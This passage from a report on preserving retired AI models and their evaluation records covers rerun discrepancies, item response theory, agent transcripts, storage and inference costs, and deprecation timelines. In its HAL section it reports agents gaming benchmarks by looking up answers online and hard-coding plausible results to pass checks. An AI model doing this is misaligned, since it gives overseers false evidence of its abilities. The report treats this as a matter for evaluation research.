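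The largest disagreement among the matched combinations was for Pythia-6.9B on a test of reasoning in everyday language. The blank answers described in the previous section came from this combination. HELM's software was set to stop at the first line break, and Pythia's text began with one, so the software cut everything and HELM recorded a score of zero. In the rerun, the model produced visible answers and scored low, but above zero. HELM had sent its requests to an outside service, Together AI, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software locally.

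On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the two sets of scores agreed about 92% of the time for each model. Here the disagreement was probably chance, because the settings call for random sampling. If a model has probability $p$ of getting a point on a given item, two independent attempts agree when both succeed or both fail:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

With $p = 0.04$ on every item, this gives $0.0016 + 0.9216$, or about 92%. Real items differ in difficulty, which raises agreement, since two attempts usually both succeed on easy items and both fail on hard ones. For an average probability $\bar{p}$, the expected agreement is

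$$\bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2\,\text{Var}(p_i).$$

The formula only approximates this case because the settings specified five outputs per item, but HELM's file contains only one and the rerun kept all five.

Several other combinations also did not fully agree. Pythia had given different answers in most of these cases, and the records did not show whether the cause was the serving software, the numerical precision or something else. "Agreement" throughout means that two scores were equal, so answers that agree may still be worded quite differently.

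### Predicting a retired model's result on a new item

If someone writes a new test item after a developer has retired a model, the archive won't contain the model's answer to it. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can sometimes use the model's stored answers to estimate how likely it would have been to get the new item right.

In its simplest version, each model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, each item $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

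$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e$, about 2.7. If the retired model has an ability of 0.5 and the new item a difficulty of 1.5, then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.5-1.5)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \approx 0.27.$$

The retired model has a predicted 27% chance of getting the item right. A model with an ability of 1.5 would have a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 2.5 would have a 73% chance. The retired model should get about 27 of 100 new items of this difficulty right, but we can't predict which ones.

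To find the abilities and difficulties, an analyst starts with a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per model and one column per item. Software then looks for values that make the answers in the table as probable as possible. Batzner and colleagues did this for three tests in Every Eval Ever:

| Test | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 69 | 198 |
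| JudgeBench, which tests models as judges of answers | 55 | 350 |
| Wordle Arena, a word game | 46 | 63 |

They report that the Wordle items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty than the GPQA items, and they expect the Wordle test to stay useful for longer. But they fitted each test separately. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point of each scale is arbitrary, and a difficulty of 1.5 on one scale may not mean the same as 1.5 on the other. The comparison therefore mainly shows how hard each test was for the models that took it, and the two sets of models differed.

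The simple formula also assumes that every item separates strong from weak models equally well, but in the MMLU figures above, mean discrimination ranges from about zero to nearly 0.5. More complex versions of the method add a discrimination value for each item, but no version can predict answers to a new item whose answer key is wrong.

### Linking old tests to new ones

The 27% prediction requires the retired model's ability and the new item's difficulty to be on the same scale. The retired model was never tested on the new item, so something else has to connect the two.

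An analyst can put two tests on the same scale by using models that took both. Suppose the old test gives the retired model an ability of 0.5 and a current model an ability of 1.5. The analyst fits the new test separately and gets an ability of 0 for the current model and a difficulty of 0 for the new item. To put the current model back at 1.5, the analyst adds 1.5 to everything on the new scale. The new item then has a difficulty of 1.5, and the retired model has a predicted 27% chance of answering it correctly. In practice, an analyst would use many shared models and fit both tests together, since one model may be unusually good or bad at the new test.

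Shared items work in the same way. If the new test includes 30 items that the retired model answered while it was available, their known difficulties fix the scale for the remaining items. This gives an archive a reason to run some established items on every model before it is retired.

Epoch AI, a research institute, applies the idea to whole benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

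$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

The fitting program finds the values that together best match the known scores. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them were tested on some of the same benchmarks as each, which lets the program place both on one scale. The method needs only average scores, so it can use results even if nobody kept the item-level data.

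If current models saw the shared items in training, the links can be wrong and make retired models look worse than they were. Suppose a current model's true ability is 1.0, but memorised answers make it look like 1.5. If it solves the new item half the time, the analyst will set the item's difficulty at 1.5 instead of 1.0. The retired model's predicted chance of solving it will then be 27% instead of 38%.

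The method fails altogether when the new test measures a different trait, because a single ability number can only predict results on tests that depend on the same ability. For example, two retired models might both score 0.5 on coding and science questions, while a new test measures how often a model admits that it doesn't know something. The formula uses their equal scores to predict the same result for both, but one may admit ignorance nearly every time and the other almost never.

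A single benchmark can measure several traits. Jiang and colleagues found four main patterns in how models differed on MMLU-Pro, and these seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than school subjects. One pattern involved multi-step calculation and another factual recall. These labels are tentative, since GPT-5 proposed them after reading the 100 most typical items for each pattern and the team then revised them. Scores on the calculation items correlated more closely with scores on two outside tests of hard science and mathematics than scores on the recall items did. An analyst predicting a retired model's result on a new mathematics test would probably do better using its score on the calculation items than its overall average.

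Linking is useful for maintaining a long-running capability scale, but it helps much less with testing retroactively for traits that earlier tests did not measure. For example, no one could have predicted from MMLU answers which models would suspect they were being tested.

### Reading agent transcripts

Transcripts give more direct evidence about such traits. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a project that tested nine models on nine benchmarks for web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service. The agents made 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The project kept every log, with 2.5 billion tokens of calls to language models.

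No team could read all of that, so Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts. A researcher writes a rubric describing a behaviour, such as taking a shortcut or breaking an instruction. A model compares each transcript with the rubric and flags those that match. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged transcripts to check the tool. Kapoor and colleagues' main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (research on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published computational results).

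Some agents gained points without doing the task as intended. On AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks. Anyone who uses the scores as evidence of research or programming ability would want to exclude these cases, and identifying them requires the transcripts.

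Other agents failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. AssistantBench's instructions prohibited guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer after finding the right information because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. In other cases, the benchmark required a blank reply when the agent found nothing, while the scaffold required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation, which the benchmark scored as a wrong answer.

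Failures with very different consequences can also get the same score. An agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so does one that makes a serious mistake. In the customer-service logs, the team found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. An airline choosing between two agents with equal scores would want to know which one did this.

The most serious discovery was that one scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included actual benchmark items among the worked examples in its prompt. The scaffold had come with the benchmark's official code. Kapoor and colleagues noticed the leak only after paying for the evaluations, and then left the scaffold out of their results. Anyone with older TAU-bench transcripts can search them for the same examples to find out which published scores are affected.

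In the logs, agents that corrected an error midway were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their work, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These correlations don't show that making an agent check its work would help by that amount, because an easier task may both leave an agent more opportunity to check its work and make success more likely.

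### How far to trust an automated reader

Reading a sample of flagged transcripts, as the HAL team did, shows how often the tool raises a false alarm. To estimate how many cases the tool missed, the team would also have to read transcripts it did not flag.

False alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviour. Suppose an archive has 10,000 transcripts and 50 of them contain a serious violation. If a reader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 40 real cases and about 100 false ones, so fewer than a third of the flags are correct. The reader is still useful, because a person can check 140 transcripts. But reporting 140 violations would be badly wrong, and the 10 missed cases would remain unknown.

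The rubric's wording matters too, and so does its scale, as the rescoring by Heidari and colleagues showed. So an archive should keep the rubric, the judge's exact version and its individual verdicts, along with any count of them. Later researchers can then repeat the count, or run a better judge on the same transcripts and see which verdicts change.

### Why HAL encrypts its transcripts

Publishing transcripts can damage the test they come from. A transcript contains the task and often a correct solution. If a developer collects it from the web as training text, later models may learn the answers. An agent that can browse may also find it during a test, as the eight AssistantBench cases show.

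The HAL team encrypts its transcripts before uploading them to Hugging Face, and its software includes a command that researchers can use to decrypt them. Encryption protects against accidental contamination because programs that collect web text get only unreadable data. It does not stop a developer who wants the answers, and anyone who reposts a decrypted transcript removes the protection for that item. An archive also has to preserve the key and the decryption software, or the transcripts will become useless.

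Jiang and colleagues describe stricter options. Testers can keep some items private for later checks, give access only to researchers who register and accept conditions, or release the data after a fixed delay. They also argue that openness helps against contamination, because developers can filter known items out of their training data and outsiders can compare results on public and private items. The filtering depends on developers choosing to do it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work over time.

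The objection is weaker for old tests. Once nearly every model solves a benchmark, leaking its answers does little further harm, and the transcripts remain useful for studying how earlier models behaved. A delayed release would suit these cases. Logs may also contain personal data, and encrypting them with a widely available key does not protect that data.

### Questions that stored text cannot answer

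A transcript contains only what the recording software received, and some developers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The reasoning stored in OpenEval's Gemini example looks like a summary because it opens with a heading and a polished statement that the model has assessed the problems. A researcher who searches such text may miss signs of deception or evaluation awareness that the summary left out. Even complete written reasoning can omit a suspicion that influenced the answer.

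Missing settings are another problem, and recorded ones aren't always informative. Kapoor and colleagues note that the software they used converted "high" reasoning effort into a limit of 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what "high" means for its own. Two records marked "high" can therefore describe quite different tests. They also warn that some agents don't report errors. If a provider refuses a request because the tester has sent too many, the agent may return nothing, which the benchmark counts as a wrong answer. A later reader can correct this only if the log includes the refusal.

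The most serious limit is the one noted at the start: stored text cannot show what the model would have done under other conditions. HAL's results on CORE-Bench Hard, which Batzner and colleagues compiled, show how much a change of scaffold alone can matter:

| Model | With the CORE-Agent scaffold | With the Claude Code scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

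Someone who had only the CORE-Agent transcripts would conclude that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than its predecessor, but it did far better with Claude Code. A careful reader of the transcripts might have noticed that CORE-Agent suited the newer model badly and guessed that another scaffold would help. However, someone had to run the model again to get the 77.8% result.

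## Keeping a retired model able to run

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a chart of AI progress that begins with GPT-2, a model from 2019. METR introduced the measure behind the chart in 2025, so it had to test older models, some of which outsiders could no longer use.

The measure is the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people attempt most of a set of 170 software and research tasks, and timed those who succeeded. They then gave AI models about eight attempts at each task and fitted a curve for each model:

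$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 10-minute horizon has a 50% chance on a 10-minute task and a 33% chance on a 20-minute one. METR measures difficulty by human times, not by other models' answers as in item response theory, so it can calculate each model's horizon separately.

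### Which old models METR could run

| Point on the chart | What METR did for the 2025 paper | What METR did for the January 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ran it on 66 very short tasks and entered zero for the other 104 | Kept the old estimate |
| GPT-3 | Ran a stand-in, davinci-002 | Kept the old estimate |
| GPT-3.5 | Ran a stand-in, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Kept the old estimate |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | Ran it | Ran it on the new tasks with the old software, before OpenAI deprecated it |
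| GPT-4, November 2023 version | Ran it | Ran it again |

GPT-2 can't run with METR's scaffold, even though its weights are public, because it can take in too little text at once. Kwa and colleagues assumed that it would have failed all the longer tasks, because davinci-002, a far more capable model, had failed them all. Leaving out these assumed scores of zero hardly changed their results.

The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were closed models that OpenAI had stopped serving. OpenAI had named davinci-002 the replacement for the original davinci from 4 January 2024, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the replacement for text-davinci-002. Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models, kept davinci until June 2024, but METR needed it after that. Kwa and colleagues tested the replacements and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. They relied on OpenAI's claim that the replacements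 performed as well as the originals, which outsiders can no longer check.

The chart is poor evidence about the original GPT-3, but using davinci-002 in its place probably has little effect on the overall trend. Horizons on the chart grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings. If davinci-002 had twice the horizon of the original GPT-3, one early point would be one doubling too high.

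In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. METR (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had never been near the frontier.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either suite, but METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both trends, which makes the match less reassuring. Among models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for the two GPT-4 versions in the table dropped by 35% and 57%. All the added tasks came from a set on which davinci-002 had scored zero, so GPT-3's estimate would probably have changed little, but the effect on GPT-3.5's estimate is harder to predict.

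Stored results are enough to correct or redo a statistical analysis, whether or not the AI models still run. METR didn't need to run any AI models to fix a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits other statistical models to the same public data.

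Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones such as scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher might safely assume that GPT-4 would fail a programming task that takes a person a month, but not how well it would judge an argument. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1, all of which METR had tested. OpenAI lists o3 and GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December.

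### What to store besides the weights

*Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) distinguishes a model's architecture, which defines a family of possible functions, from its learned parameters, which pick out one function in that family. A weights file contains only the parameters, so an archive needs several other things to reproduce the answers that users or testers got.

| Component | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
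|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Specifies the calculations that use the weights | The file is a long list of numbers with no use |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered pieces and back | With a different tokenizer, the numbers stand for the wrong pieces and the output is nonsense |
| Chat template | Marks where each message begins and who wrote it | The model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, or just answer worse |
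| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the conversation | Tone, refusals and use of tools can all change |
| Sampling defaults | Set the randomness and maximum length of answers | Answers vary more or less than they did, or stop too early |
| Safety filters | Block certain prompts and answers outside the model | Researchers see answers that users never saw |
| Tool definitions | Give the name and input format of each tool | The model requests tools that don't exist or uses the wrong format |
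| Scaffold | Runs the tools and returns their results | The model can't act as an agent |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and does the calculations on a chip | The model doesn't run, or runs with slightly different results |

Most of the other files needed to run a model are tiny compared with the weights, and a developer can copy them in minutes while the service is running. If nobody saves the system prompt then, someone would have to work out what it was from old transcripts years later.

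A wrong chat template or sampling setting is more dangerous than a missing architecture file, which is obvious because the model won't run. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead of crashing. A researcher could revive an old model with the wrong template, get poor answers, and conclude that the model was less capable than people had thought.

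Before retiring a model, the developer can run a few hundred reference prompts and store the outputs and token probabilities with it. After reviving the model, researchers run the same prompts and compare the results. This checks the whole setup, whereas comparing file fingerprints checks only that the weights are unchanged.

The inference software is the hardest part to preserve, since it depends on many other programs. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a typical collection of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. With their dependencies, these came to 11,508 software packages and about 392 million lines of code. That includes software for collecting training data and training models, so an archive that only runs finished models needs far less, though it still needs exact versions. A container, a file that bundles a program with its packages, preserves most of these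 but doesn't include the chip or its driver. An archive therefore also needs the model's architecture in a plain, documented form, so that programmers can write new software for future chips.

### The model and the product

In 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT combined a model with a system prompt, filters, web search and, for some users, notes from earlier conversations. Archiving the model preserves only one of these parts. To preserve the whole product, an archive would also need the other parts and the connections between them, and some of these can't be kept at all, such as the web as ChatGPT would have searched it on a given day.

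Whether a researcher needs the bare model or the full product depends on the question. METR wanted to know what models could do, so it put them in its own scaffolds. To find out what advice teenagers got from a chatbot in 2024, a researcher would need the product, including the filters and system prompt used at the time. Testing the bare model could be badly misleading, because a filter may have blocked the worst answers or a system prompt may have caused them.

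Capability tests partly share this problem because an agent's score also depends on its scaffold, as in the CORE-Bench results described earlier. Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a simple scaffold that carried out one command at a time, but o1 struggled with it, so they ran o1 in another scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, the model proposes six commands and scores each twice, and the scaffold carries out the one with the best average. o1's horizon of 39 minutes therefore partly reflects this procedure.

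Old models can also work poorly with new scaffolds. Kwa and colleagues' scaffold required davinci-002 to put its commands between tags in angle brackets. Even after a reminder, it wrote lines such as "bash > touch test.txt", which the scaffold could not run. An archive should keep the original scaffold for comparison with old results, but a later tester may need to write a new one to find out what the model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes trying out scaffolds on a small practice set before each full evaluation. Testers can only do this if they can run the model repeatedly, so one final session before the shutdown is not enough.

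### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even with every component in place, a revived model may not repeat its old answers word for word. One reason is random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, because the program then always picks the most probable token, but small differences can remain because of how chips round numbers.

Many models use a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the chip rounds back to 256, so the order of additions matters:

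$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Chips often keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. A large model adds up billions of products for each token, and several things can change the order:

- A service processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the software may divide up the sums differently for a batch of 5 than for a batch of 50. The same prompt can therefore give different results depending on how busy the service is.
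- A new version of the inference software may combine or rearrange steps to save time.
- Another chip has a different number of processing units and may round differently.
- If the operator stores the weights in a less precise format to save memory, the numbers themselves change, and so the effect is usually larger.

None of this usually changes which token is most probable, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the new token. If this happens at one token in 1,000, the chance that a 1,000-token answer stays the same is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For a long agent transcript with hundreds of thousands of tokens, the chance is practically zero.

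In 2026, METR moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect. It ran five models on the original tasks with both, which gives some idea of how much a new setup can affect scores.

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
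| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on one platform than on the other, and METR suspects the scaffold and its prompts caused this. The change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks large but may be due to chance. On the enlarged suite, METR compared three models and found very small differences, such as 116 versus 119 minutes for o3. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rounding, because the scaffold also changed and the models' answers were partly random. They do suggest that a careful revival can roughly reproduce an average score, even if few transcripts match.

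Engineers can make inference repeatable by writing the calculations so that the order of additions doesn't depend on batch size. The open-source inference programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes that do this, though these modes are somewhat slower. With the same chip and software, a prompt then gives the same answer every time at temperature zero, so researchers using an archive could be sure that a changed answer came from a changed prompt.

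A revived model can't reproduce the original service's exact answers unless the developer, before retiring it, ran it in a mode where batching doesn't affect answers, because nobody recorded which other prompts shared a batch with each user's. A revived model should therefore count as faithful if its probabilities on the reference prompts are close to the stored ones and its scores differ from the original scores by no more than repeated runs normally do.

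Open weights don't guarantee that a model will run correctly. METR says it has to find a provider with "stable, correct inference" for each open model.

### What storage costs

Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so take a round figure of one trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the weights fill 2 terabytes (TB). A checkpoint from which the developer can resume training is larger. With the common training method Adam, each parameter needs:

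- 2 bytes for the weight used in the calculations
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of that weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages, which determine the size of the next change.

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB per checkpoint, and a hundred of these fill 1.4 petabytes (1,400 TB).

Amazon's US list prices have for years been about $23 per terabyte per month for ordinary cloud storage and about $1 for the coldest archive storage, where retrieval can take a day or more. At those prices, one copy of each item would cost:

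| What is stored | Size | Ordinary storage for 30 years | Cold storage for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | $16,560 | $720 |
| One resumable checkpoint | 14 TB | $115,920 | $5,040 |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 200 TB | $1.7 million | $72,000 |
| 100 resumable checkpoints | 1,400 TB | $11.6 million | $504,000 |

The earlier estimate for keeping a large model for thirty years, including spare copies, was about $10,000. That is more than enough for cold storage, where three copies of the weights would cost about $2,200, but too little for ordinary storage, where it would pay for a single copy of only 1.2 TB. The estimate is therefore roughly the right size, and the choice of storage affects the cost more than any other factor in it.

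The table leaves out staff costs, price changes and the fees for transferring data out, which are often around $90 per terabyte. It also leaves out the work of moving files to new systems every few years and keeping the software usable. A few days of an engineer's time each year would cost far more over thirty years than storing the weights.

Developers have a real reason to be selective about checkpoints. Dropping the data needed only to resume training (the more precise copy of the weights and the running averages) reduces each checkpoint's size by six-sevenths. Researchers can still test the weights from every stage, but they can't resume the original training exactly where it stopped. A sensible compromise would be to keep weights from many stages and a few resumable checkpoints from important moments, such as the end of pretraining.

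### What running the model costs

To answer prompts at normal speed, the inference software has to load all the weights into the memory of AI chips. A chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H200, can hold only a small part of a 2 TB model:

$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{141\ \text{GB}} \approx 14.2,$$

so the weights alone need 15 chips. Servers usually have eight, which makes it two servers and 16 chips. This leaves about 256 gigabytes as working memory for the conversations in progress.

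At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. Cold storage of the same weights costs $24 a year, so a developer can easily keep a model's files and still have good reason to stop serving it. Storing the weights with half the precision would halve the number of chips needed, but researchers would then be testing a slightly different model.

### Cold storage with occasional revival

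An archive can keep a retired model's weights in cold storage and load them onto rented chips when researchers have enough tests to justify it. The model then remains usable without running as a permanent service.

A session would probably last one to two weeks, the time METR usually needs for a time-horizon evaluation. The evaluation's roughly 1,000 runs take about a day in theory, but the software or the tasks break and people have to check suspicious results. Two weeks on 16 chips would cost about $16,000 at the assumed rent. As a rough check, Kwa and colleagues used the equivalent of about 50,000 chip-hours to run their 16 models, including preliminary experiments. That is around 3,100 hours per model, or about $9,000 at the same rent. One two-week revival every year for thirty years would cost about $480,000, a little more than one year of permanent service.

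Researchers who can wait longer for results need fewer chips, because the software can read the weights from disk a part at a time instead of holding them all in memory. Reading 2 TB at 10 gigabytes per second takes 200 seconds, and if the model uses all its weights for every token, the software has to do this once per token. A 1,000-token answer then takes more than two days. The software can work on many prompts in the same pass, so this could be acceptable for a test of 500 short questions, but it would be far too slow for an agent that has to act hundreds of times in sequence.

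The plan also depends on someone being able to start the model after years in storage. A short trial every year or two, using the reference prompts, would reveal problems such as a missing file or an obsolete driver while the archive can still ask the engineers who built the system. Whenever the archive moves to new software, it should run the model on both the old and the new software while both still work, as METR did with Vivaria and Inspect.

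According to OpenAI's list of retirements, customers may in some cases be able to get "dedicated capacity" for a model after its shutdown. OpenAI can evidently keep some retired models running for customers who pay enough, but this commercial offer does not guarantee researchers access.

Hudson, Pauloski and colleagues (2024) argued in *Trillion Parameter AI Serving Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery* that computing centres at universities and government laboratories were well placed to host trillion-parameter models. These centres already have large machines, support staff, and systems for sharing computing time among users. The researchers proposed permanent services on dedicated machines. Running a retired model occasionally suits these centres better, because they already divide their machines among short projects.

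### What checkpoints add

Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI released in 2023, let many outsiders trace when a trait appeared during training. It includes 154 checkpoints for each model, from the untrained network to the final version. The largest model has 12 billion parameters, so its checkpoints take up about 3.7 TB at 2 bytes per parameter.

Pythia's developers also published the training data and its exact order, so researchers can find out which data a model had been trained on before each checkpoint. They restarted training from an intermediate checkpoint, with masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones, to see how this affected gender bias in the finished model. Such an experiment needs a resumable checkpoint, the data and the training code. It can give much better evidence of what causes a trait than comparing two checkpoints, which can show when the trait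 appeared.

Pythia covers only pretraining, so it is of little help in studying traits that come from teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason. Olmo 3, the more recent open family described earlier, also covers the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

The number of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can tell when a trait appeared or changed. With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, they can place a change within 1% of the training run. If a trait appears once and stays, they can test the middle checkpoint, see which half contains the change, and repeat, which takes about seven tests instead of 100. But a trait can come and go, as mentions of testing did in one of the Olmo 3 studies. Testing only a few checkpoints could easily miss such a change, and each additional test of a very large model requires another costly load of the weights.

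### Why nobody can rebuild the training record later

Training changes the weights in many small steps. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\Delta_k$ for the change at step $k$, the final weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \Delta_k.$$

The file of final weights contains only the total of the changes made during training. Many different series of changes could add up to the same weights, so nobody can calculate the missing checkpoints from that file.

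Repeating the training doesn't recover lost checkpoints either. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers can't reproduce trained models bit for bit. The rounding differences described above also occur in training, where each one affects all the later steps. Training again with the same data and code would probably produce a similar model. This might show whether a trait usually appears at a certain stage, but it would not show when the trait appeared in the original. For a large model, it would also cost about as much as the first training run, far more than storing the checkpoints.

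The data may be gone as well. Websites change, and suppliers alter how they clean their data without announcing it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such changes enter a dataset unnoticed unless the developer records the state of each source when collecting the data. The answers a model writes and learns from during reinforcement learning have no outside source, so they are lost if the developer deletes them.

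Parts of the training record can be recovered from a finished model. Pal and colleagues describe methods that estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, and others that extract some of the training texts from the model. These methods can help show that a model was trained on a certain benchmark. They do not recover the order of the texts, the settings at each step or the reinforcement learning scores, so a developer has to save those during training.

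## Model retirement, silent changes and what developers promise to keep

Outsiders can test a closed model only while its developer serves it, usually for one to two and a half years.

### From release to retirement

Hosted models go through similar stages at each large developer. Customers can use an active model freely. The developer then deprecates it by announcing that the service will end, usually naming a replacement. The model still works until retirement, when the service stops. OpenAI and Google call this last stage "shutdown". Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a "legacy" stage before deprecation, for models that will get no more updates.

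Developers vary widely in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models, three months for specialised versions, and possibly only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require faster retirement. Anthropic promises 60 days. Google promises advance notice in *Gemini deprecations* but doesn't specify how much, and the dates listed there are only the earliest possible ones.

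Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how unpredictable model retirement can be. In June 2026, Google gave 16 October as the earliest date it might shut the model down. On 18 September, it closed the 2.5 models to anyone who had not already been using them, but said that they were not deprecated and would run until further notice. On 2 November, it deprecated 2.5 Pro with 29 days' warning, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. A team that had never used 2.5 Pro and devised a new test in late September could not run the test on it.

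The table lists this winter's main retirements. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the start date comes from the model's identifier and can be a few weeks earlier than the public release.

| Model | Start | End of service | Time in service | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
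| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | They fail |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months | They fail |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 2 months | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | They fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 | 15 months | They fail |
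| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 months | They fail |

TecAdmin compiled a similar calendar on 13 November. It agrees with the developers on GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5, but Anthropic's date for Opus 4.5 is ten days later than TecAdmin's. The earliest retirement date for each of Anthropic's active models is one year after its release.

Gemini 4 Argon is the extreme case. Google called Argon its most capable model on 13 October, released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and on 1 December gave two weeks' notice that requests to Argon would be sent to Carbon instead. Researchers who began a study on the day of Argon's general release had nine weeks to collect all their data.

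When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers' fine-tuned versions of it shut down too, so a researcher who trained one to study some behaviour loses it. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals dashboard, where customers set up tests and viewed the results, to close on 30 November after a read-only period. It directs users to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Testers whose results were only in the dashboard needed to copy them out before that date.

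A retired model sometimes stays available elsewhere for a while, because Amazon Bedrock and part of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models. But published results quickly become hard to check. For example, METR's 2026 comparison of its two testing platforms used five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. If the developers keep to their retirement dates, outsiders will be unable to run any of the five through the developers' standard APIs after 22 January 2027.

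### One name, several models

A model alias can move to another snapshot without the tester noticing, whereas a retirement has a date. Google automatically moves some of its aliases to each new stable version, according to its *Model versions and lifecycle*. In 2025, for example, the alias "gemini-1.5-pro" pointed to the snapshot "gemini-1.5-pro-002".

Suppose a tester had sent the 100 airline requests to the alias "gemini-flash-latest" on 1 January, 1 March and 1 June 2026. Google pointed that alias to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so the three runs would have tested three different models. If the scores were 60%, 66% and 73%, a reader who knew only the alias might conclude that one model had steadily improved. The reader could identify the models behind the last two scores from the run dates and Google's release notes. An archive should therefore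 store developers' release notes along with the results.

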